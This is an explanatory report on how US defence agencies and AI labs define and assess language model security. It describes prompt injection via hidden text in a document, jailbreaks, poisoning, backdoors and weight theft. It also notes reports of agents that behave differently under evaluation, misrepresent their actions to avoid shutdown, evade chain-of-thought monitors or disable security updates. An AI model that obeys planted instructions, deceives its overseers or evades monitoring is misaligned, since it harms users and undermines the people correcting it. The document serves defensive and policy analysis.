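# How Defence Communities and AI Labs Frame the Security of Language Models

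## Who writes about language model security, and what do they mean by a threat?

Language model security means protecting large language models, and the people their use could harm, from attack, theft and misuse. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Two communities produce most of the public writing about their security. One is the armed forces and intelligence agencies that use the models. The other is the labs, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

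Military staff already use versions of the same models as everybody else. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War) unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on the portal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed in August 2026, and that all three models on the portal are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

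### One missing warning

Suppose an analyst at a headquarters asks a language model assistant to summarise a forty-page survey of a foreign port. On page 31 the surveyors warn that the main pier will not bear heavy vehicles. The summary covers the cranes and the depth of the water but leaves out the pier.

The page may have been left out because of an attack. Someone involved in the survey could have hidden an instruction in the file for any AI system to skip that page. Or someone could have tampered with the model's training data long before. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, describes attacks of this kind, which make the finished model summarise wrongly whenever a request contains a chosen trigger word.

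The cause may just as well have been a malfunction. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries say that language models "quite often make mistakes", since developers typically train them to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The model may also have refused part of the task without indicating it. If the surveyors had explained what load would bring the pier down, the passage may have looked like advice on sabotage, which the lab had trained the model to avoid.

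Who investigates a failure depends on its cause, which nobody knows at this point. The Pentagon's cybersecurity staff would look for an intruder, but in the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the chief information officer leaves the question of how well a system should perform to a different office. If the model refused a request, the investigation leads back to the company that trained it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, while the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers both malfunctions and attacks under a single heading, "AI incident response".

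The single heading makes some sense, because it may never be possible to tell the two apart from the evidence. Models behave partly at random, so the analyst could repeat the same request and get the pier back. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that models often develop weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut might be able to exploit it as if he had planted it.

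### How a model is made, delivered and connected

Labs train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of raw text, mostly from the internet. It acquires its abilities at this stage, including some the lab would prefer it not to have. The lab then trains it on a much smaller set of carefully written example answers. Next, people pick the better of two answers, and the lab uses their choices as a reward that steers the model towards answers people prefer. Refusals come largely from these later stages. The unwanted abilities may remain, and many attacks aim to recover them.

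Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. A lab can keep the file on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it until it no longer refuses requests.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an assistant, a developer puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation. The developer often also adds a search step, which fetches relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. To make an agent, the developer lets the model's output trigger actions, such as sending an email or running code, and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this until the task is done.

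Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to the fact that, in this arrangement, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The analyst's request, the developer's rules and page 31 of the survey all arrive as one stretch of text, and the format doesn't mark which parts are instructions and which are data. Database programmers have struggled for decades with a similar flaw, in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a web form as if it were a command.

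### The words for what can go wrong

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. For example, a user might translate a forbidden request into a less common language that the lab's safety training barely covered.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads, which it then follows against its user's interest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose text persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use the term for some attacks by the user. Here it has the narrower meaning.)

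In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. Some publishers of training data supply only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of an image classifier that sorts soldiers from civilians, which an adversary has trained to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. An adversary can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or a dishonest supplier can build one directly into the weights and give the model away.

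Theft of weights is simpler. An intruder, or an employee with the right permissions, copies the file and can then use the model without the lab's filters or account checks. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives a rival some of the stronger model's abilities without a break-in.

Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require a restart. The agent does well by the measure it was given, and no attacker is involved.

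### The institutions and their documents

The Pentagon's chief information officer writes its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 guide treats security as confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean keeping information from the wrong people, keeping it correct, and keeping the system working when someone needs it. The threats it describes include poisoned datasets, compromised hardware, and commercial products that arrive already compromised. An authorising official must accept the remaining risk before a system goes into use. The Chief Digital and AI Office handles adoption and responsible use. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management*, a self-assessment for units adopting AI, includes questions about whether a unit has a protocol for AI-specific security incidents and who its authorising official is.

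DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds work that the rest of the department cannot yet do. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the agency's SABER programme as a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. The targets are autonomous ground and air vehicles, so the results will apply to language models only indirectly.

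In its press release on the agent guidance, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) describes itself as both a combat support agency and an element of the intelligence community. Its AI Security Center issues advice to anyone running AI systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the centre's May 2025 guidance on training data covered both deliberate poisoning and data drift, in which the world gradually comes to differ from the data a model learned from. The agent guidance moves further from the subjects cyber agencies usually cover. It discusses agents that behave differently under evaluation and agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, so AI labs are no longer alone in writing about deceptive models.

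IARPA, the intelligence community's counterpart to DARPA, spent several years studying backdoors. Reese and colleagues, who wrote the final report, think detection is feasible for smaller models but call large language models an "unsolved security challenge". In a memorandum, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI. It also directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies against "malicious distillation attacks", which may include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. The defence side is therefore both a customer of the labs and responsible for helping to protect them.

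The labs publish two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which protections are required at each level of dangerous capability. For example, a lab might commit to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Customers, regulators, journalists and competitors all read system cards, whereas a Pentagon guide is for the people who must run a system and are accountable for it.

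Government testers work between the two communities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, not the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and the labs may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms, a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and one of its researchers co-wrote the NIST taxonomy.

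### The five parts of a threat model

In security, a threat model is a description of what defenders are defending against. It has five parts: the attacker, the attacker's access, the asset that needs protection, the harm if the attack succeeds, and the victim. People can't judge whether a language model is secure until they have specified all five.

Researchers have worked out access more fully than the other parts of a threat. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over some of the training data, the ability to send queries, control over documents or web pages that the model will read, and control over the weights. They also sort attackers' goals. The first three, which resemble the Pentagon's list, are disrupting the service, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information. The fourth, for models that generate text, is getting round the owner's restrictions to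 misuse the model.

| Part | A hidden instruction in the port survey | A jailbreak for a weapon recipe | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A foreign service with access to the survey | The model's own user | An intruder or employee at the lab |
| Access | A document the model will read | Ordinary queries | The servers that hold the file |
| Asset | An accurate summary | The lab's restrictions on what the model produces | The weights |
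| Harm | A convoy on a weak pier | An attack with the weapon | A rival or criminal group runs the model unsupervised |
| Victim | The analyst's own side | People who never used the model | The lab, and anyone the thief then targets |

The user is usually the victim in a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak. A military buyer whose analysts are vetted, and who wants them to get complete answers, will tend to think of prompt injection. A lab with hundreds of millions of anonymous customers has to think about jailbreaks.

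Misalignment fits the scheme awkwardly because it treats the model itself as the attacker, and people disagree about whether a program can be one. An ordinary malfunction has no attacker, so that entry is left blank.

### The limits of the public record

Armed forces and intelligence agencies classify much of what they know. The White House ordered a classified annex to its memorandum within 90 days, and it wants standard test methods for national security AI at "appropriate classification levels", with publication only where appropriate. When public documents don't mention a danger, the agencies may be withholding what they know or may not know about it, and an outsider usually can't tell which. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, DARPA is unusually frank, conceding that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely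 unknown" because researchers have mostly tried their attacks under controlled laboratory conditions. DARPA had some reason to stress this gap, since it was recruiting for a programme to fill it, but it is unlikely to have invented it.

The labs' documents have a different weakness, which is that a lab sells the product it describes and decides which tests to run and which results to publish. That is a reason to discount good news in a system card somewhat and to trust admissions more. In a passage that LLRX's *Prompt Injection* reprints, OpenAI concedes that prompt injection "remains an open challenge for agent security" and expects to be working on it for years.

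Most of the public record is also American, and even within it, members of each community disagree. In *Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda, an Air Force legal adviser, worries mainly that lawyers will leak client confidences and sensitive government information into a chatbot. He notes that the Army applies its existing information rules to language models, whereas the Navy has advised against any operational use of commercial ones, even when no sensitive information is involved. Both policies predate GenAI.mil. In the spring of 2026 the NSA endorsed advice that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Weeks later the White House called for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The first document encourages caution and the second rapid adoption, although an agency could follow both by handing out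 chatbots freely and agents sparingly.

The labs also differ in their dealings with the Pentagon. Its portal offers Grok and models from Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude was due to be added until the company insisted on contract terms prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded the freedom to use what it buys for any lawful purpose.

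## Why do the same words mean different things to the two communities?

A Pentagon official and a lab engineer can agree that a model has to be robust but test for different things, because their fields use the word differently. The official might give the model garbled radio transcripts to see whether its summaries stay accurate, while the engineer might try to get it to explain how to make nerve gas.

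The defence side has had official definitions since 5 June 2026, when the White House put them at the end of NSPM-11, its memorandum on AI in national security. The labs have no common glossary, so the best evidence of what they mean is how they arrange their system cards and what they test under each heading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, show the pattern.

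| White House term | Definition, in short | Nearest lab heading | What the lab tests there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, from chips and data to applications | None that matches; prompt injection is under "Robustness" at OpenAI and "Agentic safety" at Anthropic | Whether the model follows hidden instructions |
| Controllability | People can monitor what a system does and correct it | "Monitorability" (OpenAI) | Whether people can detect what a model is doing, even if it tries to evade them |
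| Steerability | People can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | "Alignment" (both) | Whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest with users |
| Robustness | A system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | "Robustness" (OpenAI) | Jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Reliability | A system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | "Hallucinations" (OpenAI) | False statements |

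Most of the official wording is older than language models. Confidentiality, integrity and availability come from federal information security law. The definitions of reliability and robustness follow a 2022 international standard (ISO/IEC TS 5723) almost word for word, and that standard's wording applies equally well to machines that don't use AI. Steerability was already a lab term when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 and used it to mean a customer's ability to set the model's style and task through the system prompt.

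"Controllability" is the easiest of these words to misread. The White House uses it to mean people's control over a machine, so more of it is better. OpenAI's test of "CoT controllability" measures a model's control over its own chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model that can shape this reasoning at will can hide its intentions from anyone who reads it, so a high score is a bad sign. OpenAI places the test next to one for "monitor evasion". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through Anthropic's card for its newest models, the same term appears under "evasive abilities". A procurement officer who searched either company's card for "controllability" might read a high score as a point in the model's favour.

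The labs mostly use "robustness" to mean resistance to an attacker, who may be their own customer. When OpenAI writes of "robustness against cyber abuse", it means that its refusals, filters and monitoring hold up when users try to use the model for hacking. This resistance can reduce performance. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on the false alarms of its classifiers, the separate programs that screen for misuse. A wider margin stops more jailbreaks and probably more innocent questions too. The lab can fairly call the result more robust, but a military network defender whose routine questions about malware keep getting blocked would call it less robust, in line with the White House's definition.

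Steerability and alignment both concern the aims a model pursues, but the White House describes steerability only in terms of "a given set of objectives" and doesn't say who sets them. If a thief stole a model's weights and easily retrained it to serve a criminal gang, the model would count as highly steerable. The labs use "alignment" to refer to particular values. OpenAI's chapter covers training in those values, then whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. If a model refuses a lawful military request because its lab trained it to, the lab may consider it aligned while the buyer considers it impossible to steer.

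The word "security" also has different meanings. The "cyber evaluations" in a system card measure how well the model can attack other people's computers. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on all of them, and a reader from a network defence unit could easily take this as reassurance that the product is hard to hack. OpenAI uses a sense much closer to the Pentagon's when it writes about securing its own work on Astra, listing stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. But it also lists an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it, which few cybersecurity checklists would include. OpenAI includes it because the company thinks a harmful cyber action could come from the model as well as from someone misusing it.

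### From doctored photographs to system cards

In 2019 DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began with image classifiers. Researchers had found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would make the wrong label more likely, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction.

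For classifiers, robustness has an exact definition. A classifier *f* is robust at a photograph *x*, up to a size *ε*, if an attacker can't alter the label with any change *δ* no larger than *ε*, that is, if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every such *δ*. The definition works because a photograph of a tank has one right label and because *ε* measures the attacker's strength.

A language model can give many acceptable summaries of the same port survey, and a hidden instruction can be three words long or three pages. So the labs kept the idea of an attacker, but instead of checking whether a label stayed unchanged, they checked something they could judge, such as whether the model refused or whether it obeyed the hidden text. Their narrow use of "robust" is therefore quite close to DARPA's in GARD. The White House counts bad weather as well as enemies, so its use is further from DARPA's than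 OpenAI's is, and the vocabulary doesn't divide neatly between the defence community and the labs.

"Safety" grew in the other direction, until it included almost anything that could go wrong. OpenAI published a system card with its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and one with GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card covered false statements, advice on weapons, disinformation, privacy, economic effects and users who trust the model too much.

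On 31 October 2023 Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, told a defence industry symposium that language models are "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. As evidence, he said that researchers he funded had completely bypassed the guardrails and got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. By the labs' standards, this jailbreak was a failure. The armed forces do not need ChatGPT to learn about bombs, so the answer itself did no harm to a military user. It mattered to the military because the researchers had overridden the model's training with a method Velasquez called "mathematically principled", rather than by finding a lucky phrase. He gave no success rates, and the models he discussed are long out of date.

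Two days later Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, gave a different reason for caution. She said most commercial language model systems were not mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles, although her staff had found more than 180 uses, such as debugging software and summarising texts, that could be valuable with oversight. She was asking whether the department could use the models responsibly, rather than whether anyone could break them.

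The White House kept the word "safety" until 2026. The title of President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, ended with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence" (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, in AGORA's database of AI policies). President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and uses neither "safety" nor "alignment". Some of the substance survived under other names. The White House told agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, so scientists could probably still apply for alignment funding under "steerability".

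### Red team, safety, assurance and insider threat

In American war games of the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet side. Intelligence agencies and the Army later used the name for people whose job is to argue against their own side's plans. A cyber red team imitates an enemy attacking a network, and may get in with a phishing email or a stolen password. At a lab, red teaming mostly means writing prompts that might make a model behave badly, or having another model write them. NSPM-11 calls for "joint AI red-team exercises" between agencies and labs without defining the term, so the NSA could plan to break into the data centre while the lab prepares a list of prompts. The two sides would soon clear up that misunderstanding. It is more serious when a buyer reads that a model has undergone red teaming and wrongly assumes that somebody attacked the whole system, including its document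 store, logins and connections to other software.

Safety has a narrower meaning for military engineers, who use it for freedom from conditions that could kill or injure people, or damage equipment or the environment. A safe shell doesn't explode in storage, though it is still supposed to explode when it lands. The harmlessness tests in Anthropic's card cover the company's usage policy, the wellbeing of users, and bias. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single questions than Opus 5 did, mainly on requests about illegal substances. A lab would consider this a small loss of safety, but it is irrelevant to an ammunition depot. Depot staff who saw only a good overall safety score might conclude that the model was unlikely to cause an accident, which these tests did not examine.

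"Safeguard" causes similar confusion. Federal security staff use it for a measure that protects a system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards against misuse added to the version sold as Fable. Approved organisations in security and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A lab that offers a customer fewer safeguards is showing trust in the customer, but a security officer may think the product is less protected.

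Until 2014 the Pentagon used "information assurance" for what it now calls cybersecurity. "Assurance" has since widened to mean justified confidence that a system will work as intended, including under attack. In NSPM-11 it covers testing, compliance with the law, and a rule that no vendor may be able to switch off or alter a model without the government's approval. The memorandum requires systems "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the aim is to assure that fielded systems *are* robust, steerable and controllable, which is a harder standard because good behaviour in the field is much harder to certify than good design.

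The nearest thing to assurance evidence that a lab produces is a structured argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues about catastrophic risk through a series of numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An authorising official who used the report as assurance evidence would have some grounds to think that the model won't cause a disaster, but would still need evidence that it does a specific task correctly, such as reading port surveys.

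US government policy since 2012 has defined an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The usual remedies are vetting, limits on who may see what, and monitoring of computer use. Labs worry about such employees too, but in 2025 Anthropic researchers also applied the phrase to models, which may have access to a company's email and code and could act against the company. The *Risk Report* lists "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as its first threat model under autonomy, and the protections the company describes include sandboxes, which are sealed environments that limit what a model can reach, and security for the weights. If the lab asked the government for help with insider threats, it might get the help with vetting personnel that the White House has offered, which is useful against a spy but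 not against a model.

Even when one community asks the other for its "threat model", it may receive a document it didn't expect. The "Threat Modeling" part of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with biological and chemical threats. A military buyer would more likely start with a foreign intelligence service seeking access to the buyer's own systems.

### Shared catalogues of attacks

Two reference works give both sides common names for attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hackers' methods, which security teams use worldwide. ATLAS separates an attacker's immediate purpose, such as reconnaissance, from the technique used to achieve it. Its entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams and security researchers.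 NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, draws on research papers and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and access. ATLAS is probably more useful for responding to incidents, and NIST AI 100-2 for designing tests.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) shows how the translation works in practice. MITRE staff wrote it for the people who assess federal systems, who already have a long NIST list of security controls (standard protective measures, such as restricting who can log in). It divides an AI system into its environment, platform, model and data. For each part, it matches threats, many of them from ATLAS, to controls on the list, so assessors can keep the same forms and process. For example, a poisoned training set is treated as a problem in the data, and a stolen server password as one in the environment.

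They also borrow a rule from the handling of secrets. If a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, they write, its owners must assume that the model now contains that information and protect the model accordingly, because a clever questioner might get it out. The reasoning comes from the Bell–LaPadula security model of the 1970s, which bars information from flowing from a higher level of secrecy to a lower one.

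The gaps are large, though. Kressel and colleagues exclude fairness, explainability and reliability because they do not consider them directly related to security. An assessor could therefore complete their process without learning whether the model is reliable, which is the first quality the White House asks for under assurance. Kressel and colleagues do add in a note that accidents can have consequences similar to those of attacks, and that defenders should deal with them. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude flaws that involve no attacker. And a catalogue of adversaries' techniques has no obvious place for a model that misbehaves on its own, or for a vendor that uses a contractual right to withdraw its product.

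Even within *SAFE-AI*, "information security" has two meanings. The guide is about protecting AI systems from attack, but it reprints a NIST list of twelve AI risks in which the term refers to the risk that AI makes hacking, malware and phishing easier.

### How two Air Force researchers sort the risks

Yorkman and Reith wrote *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (2025) at the Air Force Institute of Technology, but the paper is not a statement of official policy. It divides the risks of military language models into two groups. Vulnerability-centric risks are weaknesses of the model itself: leaking sensitive training data, bias, and false or unsuitable answers. Threat-centric risks come from an adversary who manipulates prompts or poisons data.

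The division is hard to apply. In ordinary risk management, a threat and a vulnerability are usually two parts of the same risk, as a burglar and an unlocked window are. Yorkman and Reith count data leakage as an internal weakness, yet they explain that models output memorised text in response to particular prompts, and an enemy can write those prompts. A warning missing from a summary could belong to either group, depending on whether someone planted an instruction to omit it, so the scheme is most useful after an investigation.

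The Air Force researchers treat misalignment as a type of misinformation, in which an answer may be true but departs from the values or requirements of the organisation that deploys the model. A correct answer that broke Air Force guidelines could therefore count as misaligned, whereas a lab can use the word to mean that the model is pursuing aims of its own. Because the deploying organisation sets the standard, even a refusal that the lab intended could count as misaligned. The researchers also use "red teaming" both for looking for bias and for attempts to jailbreak a model before release, so they clearly know the labs' sense of that term.

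The survey's discussion of manipulated prompts focuses on false intelligence reports, confused operations and propaganda. It hardly mentions jailbreakers seeking weapon recipes, who feature prominently in system cards. According to the survey, civilian developers prioritise cost, scale and user experience and may tolerate occasional errors, whereas military uses demand "near-perfect reliability". That demand is reasonable, but the survey reviews other people's work and includes no tests of its own, and it acknowledges that nobody has a provably secure way to stop a model from memorising private data.

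### One incident, written up twice

Return to the port survey whose summary left out the weak pier, and suppose that investigators did find a hidden instruction. Even choosing a form to fill in would be awkward. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2012 manual on cyber incidents has categories for intrusions, denial of service and malicious software, and a sentence of English in a survey is a poor fit for any of them. The White House's category of "AI incident response" is broad enough to fit. A cyber report might then read as follows (the details are invented):

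On 4 March an analyst received a summary of a port survey that omitted the load limit on the main pier. Investigators found an instruction to AI systems in white text on page 31. The file came from a contractor whose email account a foreign service had probably taken over. Two planners used the summary before the unit withdrew it. No data left the network. The unit has suspended the contractor's access and is checking other files from the same source.

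If the Pentagon told the lab, the lab would probably turn the incident into a test and run it many times. The next system card might contain this, again with invented figures:

Testers gave the model 1,000 documents with hidden instructions, including instructions to omit information. Without additional safeguards, the model complied in 2% of attempts, compared with 5% for its predecessor. With them, it complied in 0.5%.

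The cyber report drops these facts:

- which version of the model the analyst used, and with which system prompt
- whether the lab's filters were running
- whether the same instruction works every time or one time in fifty
- whether other models on the portal would have obeyed it
- whether the model mentioned the instruction in its written reasoning

And the system card drops these:

- who planted the text, and how it got into the file
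- what the summary was for and who acted on it
- whether the same source sent other doctored files
- what the omission could have cost, since a lost pier warning and a lost footnote each count as one failure

The planner needs to know whether to trust the other summaries in the folder. The cyber report helps with files from the same contractor, and the system card gives a rough idea of how often an attack gets through. Neither gives the rate at which the model leaves a warning out of its summary of a clean survey. Without that number, the investigators can't be sure that the white text on page 31 caused the omission.

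## How does the Pentagon decide that a language model is secure enough to use?

At the Pentagon, an authorising official reads a file of evidence about a particular system and decides whether to let it operate for a particular purpose. The Pentagon does not certify language models as secure. An official can approve a model for one job and reject it for another, and two officials can reach different decisions about the same job.

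The Pentagon uses a procedure older than language models, NIST's Risk Management Framework, which federal agencies apply to all kinds of computer systems. Its seven steps are to prepare, rate the system, choose protections, install them, check them, authorise the system and monitor it. The Department of Defense's 2025 tailoring guide adapts these steps to AI. (Tailoring means adjusting the standard protections to fit a system.) Most of the guide is advice, and units can carry out the steps in their own way, but they can't skip the authorisation.

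This section returns to the headquarters with the port surveys, before anyone there has used an AI summariser. The surveys are controlled unclassified information, which means they are not secret but the government must still protect them. The headquarters plans to run a commercial model in a cloud data centre and connect it to the folder of surveys. This invented case follows the steps of the Pentagon's real process.

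### Rating the system

The team first rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The federal standard has three levels. Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm, including deaths. Most civilian agencies protect the whole system according to the highest of its three ratings. The Pentagon follows the rules for national security systems, which keep the ratings separate, so a system can need strong protection against tampering but only weak protection against going offline.

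The summariser is rated moderate for confidentiality, the lowest rating that federal rules allow for controlled unclassified information. It is rated low for availability because the planners can read the surveys themselves if the system goes down.

Integrity is harder to rate because it depends on what people do with the summaries. If the planners always look up load limits in the original survey, a bad summary wastes their time and moderate is probably right. If they route heavy vehicles from the summary alone, a missing warning could kill someone, and the rating should be high. The planners' habits can also change, since those who have seen six months of good summaries will probably check the survey less.

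The department recommends that teams look at what a system produces and reconsider the ratings at least every time the system comes up for re-authorisation. This matters more for a language model than for most software. A summary of one survey reveals little, but an answer comparing twenty ports along the same coast might reveal where somebody plans to land. The guide warns about this kind of aggregation, in which harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined.

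The Army has worked on a simpler scheme to go with the ratings. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes three layers of protection against risks specific to AI. Every AI tool gets the basic layer, tools of strategic value to a smaller group get more, and models that "cannot be compromised" get the best defences available. Swanson, the Army official responsible for data and software engineering, says that putting a bank vault's lock on a child's piggy bank would waste money. The summariser would probably belong in the middle layer.

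Swanson also defines risk as "failing to achieve an objective", which few labs would do, and accepts that the Army has to tolerate some danger of harm or injury. By that definition, a summariser that refuses to discuss how much weight a pier can bear is a risk, even if the refusal protects somebody.

### Authorising the computers and assessing the model

The department splits an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is everything that hosts the model, such as servers, storage and network connections. The infrastructure layer goes through the full procedure and needs an authorisation to operate, but the model doesn't get an authorisation of its own.

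For a cloud data centre, the Pentagon first checks which impact level it has reached. These levels are separate from the low, moderate and high ratings. A cloud service that has passed FedRAMP, the approval scheme for the whole federal government, counts as Impact Level 2 and can hold public information. Controlled unclassified information needs at least Level 4, which adds controls specific to the Pentagon. Level 5 is for more sensitive unclassified material, and Level 6 is for information classified as secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, can give a cloud service a provisional authorisation. The headquarters' own authorising official can then build on it instead of starting again.

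The team also needs a written agreement for every outside system that the summariser exchanges data with. One reason is that network defenders might otherwise mistake the summariser for an intruder, for example if it suddenly opens four hundred files at night.

The model goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, which the Pentagon uses for components that are not complete systems. A team assesses the component, writes up the evidence and adds it to the file of the system that will contain it. For the summariser's model, the evidence would include:

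- where the model came from, and what is known about its training
- a software bill of materials, which lists the software components that come with it
- the results of vulnerability scans and security tests
- records of changes to the model

Adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization", though the authorising official makes the final decision. Labs release new models every few months, and the headquarters could move to a better one without repeating all the work on the data centre. However, this also means that the part of the system most likely to behave in a new way is reviewed less thoroughly. Replacing a model is a bigger change than updating ordinary software, because the new model may respond differently to every document in the folder.

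The bill of materials is less useful for a language model than for ordinary software. It can show that the program that loads the model uses an outdated library, but it doesn't record what the model has learned.

### Matching threats to controls

Next, the team chooses controls. Appendix B of the guide lists threats, drawn largely from MITRE's ATLAS, and pairs them with controls from the official catalogue for national security systems. The lists show whether each control applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. The list for the development stage alone has about 200 entries, so the team has to leave some out and record why.

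These eight would matter for the summariser. The last column describes what a sensible team might collect, since the guide doesn't go into this much detail.

| Control | What it is for | Evidence for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Knowing where a component came from and who has changed it | The vendor's account of the model's training and later changes |
| SR-8, notification agreements | Making suppliers report compromises | A contract clause with a deadline for warning the headquarters |
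| SI-7, integrity | Detecting unauthorised changes | A matching checksum for the weights file |
| AC-6, least privilege | Limiting access to what the job needs | Settings that let the summariser read one folder and send nothing |
| SI-10, input validation | Checking what goes in | A filter that finds white or invisible text in surveys |
| SI-15, output filtering | Checking what comes out | A check that every load limit in a survey also appears in its summary |
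| CA-8, penetration testing | Attacking the system to find weaknesses | A report on attempts to plant instructions in surveys |
| SI-4, monitoring | Noticing trouble during use | Logs of requests and answers, and someone who reads them |

SI-7 shows the strength and limits of this approach. Its check uses a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if even one number in the weights changes. If the code matches the one the vendor supplied, nobody has altered the file since it left the vendor. The check can't detect flaws that were already in the model, such as a backdoor from a poisoned training set. To avoid backdoors of that kind, the department relies mostly on choosing trustworthy suppliers. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the headquarters can't calculate the code and has to trust the vendor.

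SR-8 has a similar limit, because a vendor can only report a compromise that it has discovered.

Some entries fit language models poorly. The development list includes "Reduced Complexity" as a control for AI models, which is hard to achieve in a model with billions of learned parameters. The operation list includes "Predictable Behavior", which in the official catalogue means that a system responds to invalid input in a predictable, documented way. A language model has no clear category of invalid input, and it responds to an odd sentence in a survey as it would to any other sentence.

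The attack from page 31 of the port survey is easy to miss in the appendix, which lists twenty-three threats to a system in operation, from theft of intellectual property to "Injection Attacks", and gives one short paragraph of remedies for all of them. The guide doesn't explain whether "Injection Attacks" means prompt injection or the older attack on databases. A team that already knew about prompt injection could find suitable controls in the lists, but other teams might well protect only the database.

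### Unfixed weaknesses and the final decision

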